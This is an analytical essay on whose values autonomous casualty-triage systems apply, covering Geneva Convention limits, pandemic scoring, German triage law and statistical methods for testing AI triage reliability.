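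A defender of In the Moment can answer that treatment already depends on the values of whichever medic arrives first, and that casualties don't choose their medic. A surgeon who commands a field hospital is also responsible for what happens there, which is a reason to let that surgeon set the priorities. Both points have some force, but hospitals tolerate differences between medics largely because they can't remove them, whereas engineers could easily give every hospital the same settings. Copying one person's preferences into a system also spreads them further. If ten medics share the triage at a disaster, one medic's unusual view affects about a tenth of the casualties, but it affects all of them if a system modelled on that medic does all the sorting.

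### Favouring one's own unit, or the blameless

Two of the attributes that McVay and colleagues measured, favouring members of one's own unit and favouring patients who are not to blame, may be unlawful grounds for priority in war. The First Geneva Convention protects wounded and sick members of armed forces. Its article 12 forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, and states that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment" (Centre for International Law, *1949 Geneva Convention I*, 1949).

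A soldier's unit isn't on the list of forbidden distinctions, and a lawyer might argue about whether it is "similar" to nationality. The sentence about priority makes that argument unnecessary, because neither belonging to the medic's unit nor being innocent of the attack is a medical reason. The ICRC, the Red Cross body associated with the Geneva Conventions, explains that even fighters become protected once they are wounded and stop fighting. A wounded enemy who has just shot two of the medic's friends must therefore still be treated in the order his wounds require.

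Article 12 doesn't apply to a train crash, but doctors' codes are similar. Bobier and Hurst, in *Battlefield Triage A Resolvable Moral Tragedy*, quote the World Medical Association's Declaration of Lisbon, which requires that any choice between patients for a scarce treatment be based on "medical criteria" and made without discrimination. They also quote the American Medical Association's code, which puts patients' welfare above a physician's obligations to other groups.

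The programme's best reply is that measuring a preference doesn't mean endorsing it. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) treats it as an open question whether AI should reflect trusted people's morals and which of their characteristics matter most, and includes the programme's ethical and legal advisers in the discussion. Measurement could also help to enforce article 12. If a questionnaire shows that a commander strongly favours their own unit, engineers can set the system's target for that preference to zero before it is used.

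This reply works for the questionnaires, but less well for the systems. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as making an AI decide as a particular expert would. That is harmless when the patients are invented, but in the field, a system built this way would act on the preference unless someone had removed it first.

Bobier and Hurst argue that a physician may use nationality as a tiebreaker between patients with similar wounds. In their example, a soldier and an enemy combatant arrive with similar gunshot wounds to the abdomen, and the only physician has time to stabilise one of them. They argue that a coin toss would satisfy the medical profession's demand for impartiality, but could damage morale and break the promise of mutual aid between soldiers. They consider the situation a moral tragedy, in which every option involves a wrong and favouring the compatriot is the least bad one.

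The wording of article 12 leaves little room for using nationality as a tiebreaker, because nationality is not a medical reason even when the medical reasons are equal. A coin toss isn't a medical reason either, but it gives neither man priority for who he is. The tiebreaker is also harder to limit in software than in a thought experiment, because two estimates are almost never exactly equal and engineers would have to decide how close counts as a tie. If differences of up to 0.1 count, the system would treat a compatriot whose chance of survival rises by 0.40 with treatment before an enemy whose chance rises by 0.49. Over 100 such pairs, that would mean nine fewer expected survivors.

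Military practice is already less impartial than the text. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* notes that mass-casualty rules may require carers to get compatriots back into battle before treating people with worse wounds. *Clinical Partnering* presents a case in which international forces normally send local casualties to very poor local hospitals. In *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel*, a doctor recalls having 25 consultation coupons for several hundred people, and a nurse who insisted that local soldiers be seen while 30 children were dying.

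A system that learned from such missions could mistake an eligibility rule or a nurse's pressure for the doctor's own values. So even a doctor who wants to be impartial may be a poor example to copy.

### What pandemic protocols counted

An emergency service can adopt a fixed public protocol instead of copying a person. This treats patients alike wherever they are, and lets people read and challenge the rules before they need treatment. But the value judgements can be hard to see once experts have turned them into points. Hospitals faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they feared running out of ventilators.

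Many American hospitals adopted versions of a framework that the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo published in 2020. A patient got one to four points for current organ failure, based on the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems. Other illnesses likely to shorten the patient's life added two or four points. Patients with the lowest totals had priority for ventilators.

| Patient | Points for organ failure | Points for other illness | Total |
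|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 |

E gets the ventilator, although D has less organ failure and so, by this measure, a better chance of surviving the present illness. The framework ranks E higher because it also counts years of life afterwards, which is a defensible aim but not the only one.

Disability organisations objected to several American triage plans in 2020. An older Alabama plan named severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator, and the state dropped it after the federal health department's civil rights office intervened. Scoring patients on long-term survival can also give disabled people lower priority without naming any disability, because many disabilities come with conditions that shorten life.

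The organ-failure points caused a different problem. Analyses of American hospital records found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death compared with white patients'. This seems to be partly because SOFA uses creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function that is often raised in people with long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans. A Black patient could therefore get a worse score than a white patient with the same chance of survival. This is a mistake under almost any set of values, including "save the most", and better calibration could reduce it, though it wouldn't settle whether to count later years of life.

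*Moral Distress, Conscientious Practice, and the Endurance of Ethics in Health Care* rejects such scoring altogether and argues that clinicians should keep deciding by each patient's medical needs, even in a crisis. This protects patients from losing treatment because of a statistical forecast. But when D and E both need the last ventilator, need alone doesn't determine who gets it.

### Two German decisions

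In Germany, people with disabilities took the question to court before a shortage had forced doctors to choose. Nine people complained that the state had failed to protect them. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed one complaint as inadmissible but agreed with the others in *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021). It held that parliament had a duty to act because disabled people risked being disadvantaged in life-and-death decisions and couldn't protect themselves.

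The judges examined professional guidelines that explicitly ruled out disability as a criterion but counted other serious illnesses and frailty against a patient. They feared that doctors might equate a disability with such illnesses, or assume that a disabled patient would recover badly. They accepted likelihood of survival as a criterion, provided it meant only surviving the acute illness. Under that test, D would be treated before E.

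Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains that doctors could consider only the patient's current, short-term chance of survival. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Parliament also banned ex-post triage, which means withdrawing intensive care from one patient to give it to another.

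*Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) objected that this ban made the other rules practically irrelevant. If all 20 beds on a ward are full, a new arrival can't displace anyone, even with a much better chance of survival. The survival test applies only when a bed becomes free and several people are waiting for it, so the order of arrival decides most cases.

Doctors challenged the law, and in a decision published in November 2025 the court declared section 5c void. It found that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it because such rules are a matter for the German states. The court did not rule on the law's values. Two of the eight judges dissented. Germany still has the duty from 2021 to protect disabled people, but no longer has the law that was meant to fulfil it.

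Berlin's government has told the state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, that it will work with the other states on a new uniform rule. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, was still calling for such a rule in April 2026 in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. It wants to keep the ban on ex-post triage and to exclude age, remaining life expectancy and any assessment of quality of life as criteria. It also wants to stop doctors from comparing survival chances once several patients each have a real prospect of surviving.

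That last proposal goes well beyond the 2021 decision and could lead to many more deaths. Suppose two patients will die without the one free bed, and with it one has a 90% chance of surviving and the other 20%. Giving the bed to the first patient yields 0.9 expected survivors, while giving each an equal chance of the bed yields 0.55. The alliance considers such comparisons especially open to discrimination, and the American experience with SOFA lends some support to that view.

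Section 5c covered intensive care during shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease, so it would not have governed triage after a bombing, but its reasoning still matters for autonomous triage. Quality of life was one of the attributes in Cohn and colleagues' studies. A system that copied a medic's views on it would judge whose life is worth more to the person living it, usually without asking them, and disabled people have good reason to fear that judgement.

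### Public opinion, in calm and in crisis

An emergency service could also ask the public which values should set the order of treatment. The strongest argument for this is that anyone might become a casualty, so the people who bear the risk would help to choose the rule. The main danger is that a majority could vote to remove a minority's protection, as disabled people in Germany feared.

The result also depends on how the service combines the answers. Suppose 60% of people want to count everyone's gain equally, and 40% want to give the worst-off patient's gain a weight of 1.5. A majority vote gives a weight of 1, so the medic treats B and C. Averaging gives a weight of 1.2, which raises A's gain from 0.4 to 0.48, and the medic treats A.

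A service would have to consult people before a disaster, so it matters whether their views change during one. *Do Moral Views Change during a Crisis?* (Strand, Gustavsson and Tinghög, 2025) tested this with 1,404 people in the United Kingdom. Half first read that a natural catastrophe had left their country unable to treat everyone. All then rated three principles from Swedish health law on a seven-point scale, some in the law's abstract wording and others in a more concrete version.

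| Principle | Average support | Effect of the crisis | Effect of concrete wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal human dignity | 6.20 | Slightly lower | None detected |
| Priority to greater need | 5.58 | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Cost-effectiveness | 4.84 | Slightly lower | Higher |

The researchers had expected a crisis to increase support for efficiency, but it reduced it. The effects were tiny, accounting for no more than 0.6% of the variation in support for any principle, and the ranking of the principles stayed the same. Two of the three effects were no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out participants who had failed an attention check. Wording mattered much more, accounting for 4 to 5% of the variation in support for need and cost-effectiveness.

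This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to settle the values in advance. It is weaker evidence about people in real danger, because participants only read a short description of a catastrophe. *How German and Italian Laypeople Reason about Distributive Shortages during COVID-19* found that moral judgements did vary with fear and how close the emergency was in time, as well as with age and country.

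The effect of wording is a bigger problem for engineers, because a program can't distribute care "according to needs" until someone defines need, and in the experiment a concrete definition reduced support for the principle. Agreement ratings can't determine how much weight to give A either, because someone can rate both need and cost-effectiveness six out of seven and have no view on whether to treat A or the other two. Strand and colleagues avoided asking for such trade-offs because people tend to favour whichever value stands out most in a direct comparison.

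### Fair procedures, lotteries and patients' wishes

If people can't agree on the values, they may still agree on how to choose them. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed four conditions for making that choice, which they call accountability for reasonableness. Decision-makers must publish their rules and reasons. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to challenge decisions and have them revised. Someone must enforce the other three conditions.

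This procedure is attractive because a patient who loses out under the rule can see why it exists and had a way to contest it. But two committees could meet all four conditions and still choose different weights. A casualty also can't appeal in the ten seconds a responder spends on each person, and the German requirement for two independent examinations would be impossible to meet at a large bombing. So the procedure has to take place before the disaster, and a review afterwards can help only future casualties. The Deutscher Behindertenrat wants disability organisations to have at least as much say in new German rules as medical societies have.

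A lottery avoids ranking people's worth and gives everyone with an equal claim an equal chance. It also loses little expected benefit when the options are close. If treating A gains 0.4 and treating the other two gains 0.45, a coin toss between these options gains 0.425 on average, 0.025 less than the best plan. A machine can run and record a fair draw instantly. It is harder to decide which claims are equal. Someone who thinks that only numbers matter will not treat 0.4 and 0.45 as equal, while the Deutscher Behindertenrat would apparently treat even 20% and 90% as equal. Bobier and Hurst's worry about public anger also applies, since a family may find it harder to accept a coin toss than a reason they disagree with.

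The patient's own wishes have the most direct claim to respect, because it is the patient's life. The patient should also be the one to judge quality of life. A man may refuse an operation that would leave him with a disability he couldn't accept, but a medic has no right to assume he would refuse. McVay and colleagues mention that a future system could act as a patient's advocate and bring the patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions.

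But patients' wishes can't decide who is treated first when A, B and C all ask for help. They can affect the order if A refuses treatment, because the medic can then go to B and C. Many casualties can't speak, and one who says "take my daughter first" may be in shock. In armed forces, patients' wishes count for less. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* notes that tactical medicine puts the mission before the individual soldier's care and so restricts the soldier's autonomy. The First Geneva Convention also bars wounded soldiers from renouncing the rights it gives them, which protects them from commanders who might press them to do so.

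### Fixed limits and a declared weight

Each of these sources suits some parts of the decision better than others, so they could be combined. Law and medical ethics would rule out certain grounds for priority, and the system would choose among the remaining options using values that a public body had declared beforehand.

ATRACT, a British university project, offers part of such a design. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that finds wounded soldiers with thermal and ordinary cameras and sends their vital signs to a medic. The medic sets the priorities, so the drone only supports the decision. Developers work through a short compliance checklist and then a longer questionnaire that requires them to write down their ethical reasoning.

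Lee and colleagues recommend fixed rules for non-negotiable requirements, such as the limits set by the Geneva Conventions, and learned behaviour for adapting to circumstances within those rules. No order should be able to override the rules on casualty priority. This would protect patients from unlawful orders and from forged ones, for instance if an enemy imitated a commander's voice to send the drone past critically injured soldiers.

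The framework is still largely a plan, as Lee and colleagues published it before the drone had reached testing. They explicitly leave the ethics of fully autonomous triage to others. A medic makes the final choice, and could still favour their own unit even if the drone's report is impartial.

For casualties A, B and C, the combined design could work as follows:

1. The system ignores each casualty's unit, nationality, blame for the incident and expected quality of life.
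2. It estimates how much treatment would raise each person's chance of surviving the injury.
3. It applies the declared weight. With a weight of 1.5 for the worst-off, A goes before B and C.
4. If the totals are too close for the estimates to separate, it draws lots.

Hospitals that used the same weight would treat identical casualties alike, which answers the objection to copying individual medics. Letting each commander choose a weight between 1 and 1.5 would revive that objection, because A's treatment would again depend on who was in command. A service might accept this if missions really differ, but it would need to publish the reason for each weight. In the Moment's methods could still show whether a system follows the declared weight and how far that weight departs from what medics would choose.

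Another way to declare values is to rank them. Swedish law ranks the three principles that Strand and colleagues tested, with human dignity first, need second and cost-effectiveness third. A ranking is easier to explain than a weight of 1.5, but it can produce extreme results. If need means severity and always comes before efficiency, the medic must spend all ten minutes on A even if that adds only 0.01 expected survivors instead of 0.45. If need means capacity to benefit, A loses priority with a gain of 0.01 but still goes first with a gain of 0.4, because B and C would each gain less. The public body would have to define need as well as rank the principles.

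Excluded characteristics can also affect priority through errors in the estimates. A robot that tests alertness by speaking may record a deaf casualty as unresponsive. A responder using START would then give that person a red tag for failing to follow commands, which may be too high a priority. Under SALT, the same failed check leads to a judgement about survival, and the person could be tagged expectant. Neither protocol mentions deafness. Lee and colleagues warn that cameras may also miss injuries on darker skin if the training images mostly show lighter skin. Removing references to race and disability from the software would not correct either error.

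Frailty is a harder case because it can be a sign that a patient is less likely to survive surgery tonight, and the German judges accepted short-term survival as a criterion. Leaving out everything related to frailty would make the survival estimate worse, but including it could bring back the stereotypes that worried the judges. The Deutscher Behindertenrat would count another illness only where it directly affects the patient's immediate survival. That rule is sensible, but applying it to an individual takes medical knowledge that a robot with a camera may not have.

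It is also unclear who has the authority to declare the weight. An elected government can plausibly do so for its own ambulance service. But its army's system will also sort enemy soldiers, allied soldiers and foreign civilians, who have no vote and may come from countries that would have chosen differently. Article 12 protects wounded enemy soldiers from being placed last because of their nationality, but it doesn't determine how much extra weight the worst-off casualty should get. For that, they depend on values chosen by the other side.

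## Measuring reliability without an answer key

A public body that declares how much weight to give the worst-off casualty will want to know whether the system applies that weight. A scan can show whether the system was right about a chest wound, but checking the weight requires a different kind of test.

### Three kinds of test case

Some cases have a reference answer. If surgeons find that a talking casualty was bleeding into the chest, that casualty needed immediate treatment. In other cases, experts would disagree on the best choice but agree that some choices are indefensible. For a man with a broken thigh and a fast pulse, some might choose the immediate category and others delayed, but none would choose minor. In some contested cases, experts can defend every available choice. If a medic can treat either casualty A or both casualties B and C, any system would pass a test that accepts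 both answers.

| Kind of case | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | Under-triage and over-triage, counted separately |
| Acceptable set that excludes some choices | Share of choices that fall inside the set |
| Contested case with every choice defensible | Consistency, and match with the declared values |

To sort cases this way, testers should ask experts for every category they would defend, not only their favourite. Suppose that in one case, all ten experts would accept either immediate or delayed, and six slightly prefer immediate. In another case, six would accept only immediate and four only delayed. If each expert has to name one category, both cases produce a 6–4 split, although the experts disagree much more in the second. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that forced choices lose information in this way even when raters make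 no mistakes.

A majority vote doesn't give a contested case a reference answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that 94% accuracy against experts' labels doesn't mean a system is right about 94% of patients, because other experts might have chosen different labels.

Testers should also score the priority itself, not the quality of the written explanation. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single medical errors into chatbot answers and had language models mark both versions against checklists. The most common result was the same score for both. On HealthBench, a widely used set of health questions, the checklists favoured the original answer only slightly more often than chance (0.599 against 0.5). They were better at catching under-triage than wrong doses, because the checklist writers had often anticipated under-triage.

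### Why agreement with experts misleads

Suppose 60% of experts choose "immediate" for a certain type of injury and 40% choose "delayed". A program that always answers "immediate" agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen experts agree with each other 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The program looks better than an expert, although it never examines the patient. Its advantage is largest when experts split 75 to 25. It then agrees with an expert 75% of the time, while two experts agree 62.5% of the time.

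Marking against the majority vote makes this worse, because the program then scores 100% and the average expert 60%. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculate that an expert has about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such cases. With a pass mark of 80%, nearly every expert would fail and the program would pass.

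Elangovan and colleagues found a similar effect with chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled 500 images, and the researchers compared the majority label for each image with the labels from three other radiologists and several AI models. The table shows how often each radiologist and model agreed with the majority on whether an image contained a support device, such as a pacemaker.

| Split among the five radiologists | Images | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
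|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models trailed the radiologists by 26 percentage points on the unanimous images, but by only five to seven on the most divided ones. On the F1 score, another common measure, the models did slightly better than the radiologists on the divided images. A test of mainly divided images would have hidden how weak the models were. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

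Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, as the South African ambulance crews did. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter. If 90% of the experts' labels are correct, a perfect system agrees with the labels 90% of the time. But so does a system that copies all the experts' mistakes and makes as many of its own elsewhere, even though it is right only 80% of the time. Resnick and colleagues would use the results of surgery, a scan or follow-up instead of labels where these can establish the truth.

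### Scoring against every expert's answer

Where no objective answer exists, Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing the system with one expert at a time and averaging the results. If 60% of experts would answer "immediate" and 40% "delayed", those answers score 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. They also compare systems with expert panels of different sizes. In this case, the majority vote of three experts would match a fourth expert about 53% of the time. A program that always answers "immediate" would still score 60%, because that is the answer an expert is most likely to give, so the average can't show whether a system has examined the patient.

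Medical schools have long used a related method, the script concordance test. Students read a case and a possible diagnosis, then judge whether a new finding makes the diagnosis more or less likely, on a scale from −2 (almost ruled out) to +2 (almost certain). An answer earns credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose it. If six of ten members chose +1 and three chose 0, an answer of +1 earns full credit and 0 earns half.

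Students can exploit this scoring. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) calculated that someone who answered 0 to every question in a cancer-treatment test would score 52.2, while medical students averaged 51.6. When the researchers removed every question for which 0 was the panel's most common answer, the score for always answering 0 fell to 27.7.

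A triage system could score well by putting most casualties in a middle category. Testers should therefore publish the score a system would get by assigning every casualty to the same category, for each category, and choose cases so that the panel does not favour the same category in most of them.

Scores also depend on the panel. Lubarsky and colleagues cite research that recommends at least 15 panel members for important exams. In *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, the same 985 students had a median score of 69.1 when scored against a panel of 20 junior doctors and 65.4 against 20 experienced physicians. A triage system's score would likewise depend partly on whom the testers chose for the panel.

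Another approach is to run a system repeatedly and check whether its answers split the way experts' answers do. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 medical dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 language models, asking each model ten times. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models usually gave the same answer every time, and their answers varied no more on the dilemmas that divided the physicians than on the rest.

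A system meant to show a medic the range of expert opinion should reproduce a 60–40 split among experts, but a system that applies a declared weight should not, because doing so would give identical casualties different priorities at random.

### Kohane's pairwise method and the declared weight

*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) tested triage preferences by presenting patients in pairs. For each pair, a doctor has one appointment available tomorrow and must choose which patient to see. The choice gives an order of priority, which is what triage needs, and the doctor doesn't have to put a number on anyone's urgency.

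Kohane, a physician, made this choice for 200 pairs of invented patients. Three models, all now old, then chose three times each for the same pairs. After that, the models saw Kohane's decisions on 100 other pairs and chose again. His Alignment Compliance Index combines two changes:

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ × (P_after − P_before)

C is a model's average agreement with the physician, and P is the average agreement between the model's own runs, both measured here by kappa. The weight λ, which Kohane set to 1, determines how much the change in P counts. The examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with him from 0.17 to 0.26, but lowered Gemini Advanced's from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.17 to 0.05. Showing a system its commander's past decisions can therefore reduce its agreement with the commander.

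The index can mislead. When Kohane told GPT-4o to choose whichever patient stood to gain more years of healthy life, its agreement with him fell by 0.08. But its answers became identical across runs, which raised the second term by 1.14, and the resulting index of 1.07 was the highest in the study. A system can therefore get a high index by disagreeing with the physician in the same way every time, so testers should report the changes in agreement and consistency separately.

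The standard also came from one physician, Kohane, who made each choice only once. In the kidney studies, people went against their own usual answer in 12 to 14% of controversial choices, so part of the disagreement with Kohane may have come from inconsistency in Kohane's own choices. Having Kohane judge some pairs again would show how much.

Comparing patients in pairs also allows a check that needs no expert. If a system puts patient 1 before patient 2, patient 2 before patient 3, and patient 3 before patient 1, the final order depends on which pair it compares first.

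To check declared values, testers can use a model's choices to infer how much weight it gives each value. Chandak and colleagues did this for four principles of medical ethics. They labelled which principles each option promoted or violated, then found the weights that best explained a model's choices. The results depended on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the options, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models.

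The weight for the worst-off is easier to measure because the options differ in numbers. Treating B and C adds 0.45 expected survivors. With a declared weight of 1.5, the system should switch to A once A's gain exceeds 0.30, since 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. Testers can raise A's gain in small steps until the system switches. If it switches at 0.36, it is applying a weight of 0.45 / 0.36 = 1.25 instead of the declared 1.5.

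### Changes that should and should not matter

Consistency tests run a case more than once and compare the choices. The simplest test repeats the case unchanged to measure random variation, and the next simplest rewords it. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the value-laden sentences in their dilemmas, three models changed their choice less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the dilemmas were unchanged. When the researchers reversed the values at stake, such as what a patient wanted, the models changed their choice 23% of the time.

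That last comparison is essential because it checks whether the system changes its answer when relevant details change, as it should. A program that marks everyone as immediate would pass every stability test, since those tests only check that the answer stays the same when irrelevant details change.

Reordering the options is an equally simple check. Suppose a system chooses A in 90% of runs when A is listed first and in 50% when A is listed last. If a test always listed A first, the system would appear to have a firm preference for A, even though much of that preference comes from A's position.

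Testing whether a model responds to a trait that shouldn't matter, such as gender or nationality, also requires measuring how often its answers change when the text is only paraphrased. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure is not by itself evidence of bias. They also reanalysed an earlier test that had reported sensitivity to gender and tone. Only 5 of 120 comparisons differed significantly from the effect of rewording, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% level.

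The same caution applies to *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which adds one non-clinical phrase at a time and switches off the models' random sampling. Switching it off removes chance variation between runs, but a model may still react to any added phrase, regardless of its meaning. Adding a neutral phrase of similar length would show how large that effect is.

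*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with physicians. The researchers rewrote cases to change the patient's gender or tone, and kept only those in which most physicians still gave the same recommendation. On the rewritten cases, the physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Some of the physicians' stability comes from how the cases were selected, but accuracy on the original cases still did not predict stability well. GPT-4o slightly outscored the physicians on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by about ten points when patients described their symptoms in more colourful language.

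Testers should also record the direction of each change. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 emergency-department cases based on hospital records. All five models exceeded the preset limit of priority changes in 5% of pairs, with rates from 9.9% to 43.8%. Nemotron-3-Super changed its priority most often, but almost equally in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1 under-triaged women about twice as often as men. Random sensitivity to wording would not produce such a lopsided result, so DeepSeek-V3.1 has the clearer bias even though Nemotron is less stable.

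The last test is to delete observations. In *CLExEval* (2026), clinicians ranked the most important clues in 40 cases and removed them step by step. For triage, a tester might delete the pulse from a case in which it is the only sign of internal bleeding. The system should then lower its confidence, request another measurement or hand the case over. Deleting a fact that doesn't matter should change very little. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) used 100 pairs for each kind of deletion to test software that matches patients to medical trials. The software's confidence fell more when critical facts were missing.

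### Testing calibration and handing over

Evaluators can test calibration by grouping cases by the probability the system stated and comparing that probability with how often the prediction turned out to be true. If a well-calibrated system gave 200 casualties a 30% chance of internal bleeding, about 60 should have it, and the number would usually fall between 47 and 73 by chance. With only 20 casualties in the group, anything from two to ten would be unremarkable, so a small test can miss even serious miscalibration.

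Testers can check a system's confidence about facts, such as whether a patient is bleeding. In a contested case, they have no correct answer to check against if the system is 70% confident that patient A should be treated first. They could compare the 70% with the share of experts who would choose A, but that measures how well the system predicts expert opinion.

A test of whether a system hands over the right cases has to include cases it should handle itself. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) presents questions with and without essential facts, and with and without the option of declining to answer. A system that always declines would do well on the questions with missing facts and badly on the complete ones. If the system answers in prose, its results also depend on the grader. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that models looked more or less safe depending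 on whether people or a model from the same provider judged them.

Suppose a system would make 50 dangerous errors if it decided 1,000 cases alone. Instead, it hands 100 of the cases to medics. If it picked those at random, it would avoid about five errors. If it picks well and avoids 40, ten errors remain among the 900 cases it keeps, a rate of 1.1% instead of 5%. But suppose the medics make 25 dangerous errors on their 100 cases, because these are the hardest ones and the medics are busy. The total is then 35 errors in 1,000 cases, or 3.5%, which is better than 5% but much worse than 1.1%. A fair test therefore counts the errors in all 1,000 cases, along with any harm to patients caused by waiting for a decision.

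### What outcomes can't show

Survival outcomes don't show whether the system chose correctly, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. If the medic treats A first and A lives while B dies, no record shows whether B would have lived if the medic had treated B instead. Even a correct choice often ends badly, since a patient with an 80% chance of survival after treatment dies one time in five.

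Treatment also changes the outcomes that testers would use to judge how urgent a case was. Suppose a system marks 100 casualties like A as immediate, each with a 30% chance of surviving without treatment and 80% with it. Medics treat them all, and 80 survive. If a tester counts only those who died as urgent, the 80 survivors will be recorded as over-triaged, even though treatment saved about 50 of them.

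The opposite error is more worrying. If a system wrongly marks a casualty as expectant (unlikely to survive) and she dies because nobody treats her, her death makes the label look correct.

The data contest in the DARPA Triage Challenge used treatment as the standard, which has a related weakness because clinicians may base treatment partly on the system's own priorities. Clinicians' decisions can also hide a model's bias. Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek-V3.1's priorities with hospital admissions and found almost no difference in accuracy between men and women, although the paired test showed that the model under-triaged women. If doctors admit too few women, a model with the same tendency will appear accurate.

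Random assignment would solve the problem of the unseen alternative. A system that chooses at random between options with nearly equal totals already provides it, since the two groups differ only by chance. But comparing such close options takes a very large trial. If treating A saves 2.00 of the three casualties on average and treating B and C saves 2.05, a trial would need about 3,400 groups of three in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

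### How many cases are enough

If a system's true failure rate is r, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
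| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if Team Chiron's network had made no mistakes on its 20 casualties, its failure rate could still have been 14%. For larger tests, r is close to 3/n.

Only cases in which the failure could occur count toward the total. If one casualty in ten has hidden internal bleeding, testers need about 3,000 casualties to find 300 such cases. Good systems can also fail a test that allows no failures. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases meets a 1% limit, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 cases. Testers can allow one failure if they decide to beforehand, but they then need about 470 cases to show that a system meets the same 1% limit.

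All of this assumes independent cases, but casualties from one incident are not independent because they share the same smoke, light, type of injury and perhaps the same faulty camera. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of casualties per incident and ρ is the correlation between their results. Ten incidents with 30 casualties each provide 300 cases. With a correlation of only 0.1, these are equivalent to about 300 / 3.9 = 77 independent cases, and a perfect score is then consistent with a failure rate of up to 4%.

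The same applies to several versions of one written case, such as the 16 variations of each vignette in the ChatGPT Health test. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) handles related answers by resampling whole questions. From 180 answers to 13 questions, it estimated an error rate of 4.7%, with an interval from 2.6% to 6.9%. Resampling doesn't help if there were no failures, because every new sample will also contain none. In that case, testers can treat each incident as one case. If ten incidents produce no failures, the system could still fail somewhere in up to 26% of incidents.

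Deploying one model everywhere creates the same dependence on a larger scale. Suppose a thousand medics each miss 1% of casualties at random, while a model misses every casualty who has a particular sign of poisoning, which 1% of casualties have. Over many years, both miss the same number. But after a chemical attack in which everyone has that sign, the medics still miss about 1% and the model misses everyone. Testing the model in a hundred similar hospitals would not reveal this, but testing it on a few very different kinds of incident might.

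Chandak and colleagues found that value priorities varied about as much among the 12 models as among the physicians, but a region that installs only one model gets none of that variety.

### A test plan for one system

For example, an emergency service might want to show that a robot system makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1% of patients with life-threatening injuries. The system decides which casualty gets the next medic and applies a declared weight of 1.5. A dangerous error here means placing such a patient in the minor or expectant category without handing the case over. The service fixes the software version, the cases and the limits before testing, and the engineers see none of the cases.

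| Test | Cases | Result that fails the system |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 300 patients with life-threatening injuries, confirmed by scan or surgery, from separate accidents | One dangerous error |
| Over-triage | 300 patients with minor injuries, from separate accidents | More over-triage than medics who see the same patients |
| Acceptable sets | 60 unrelated written cases, each with at least 15 experts | One choice outside the set |
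| Declared weight | The choice between A and the other two, with A's gain varied and the options reordered | A switch to A below a gain of 0.28 or above 0.32 |
| Irrelevant traits | Written cases with nationality, unit, gender or blame changed | More changes than rewording causes, or a clear lean in one direction |
| Deleted observations | Cases without the finding that reveals the injury | No greater tendency to hand over than when an unimportant finding is missing |
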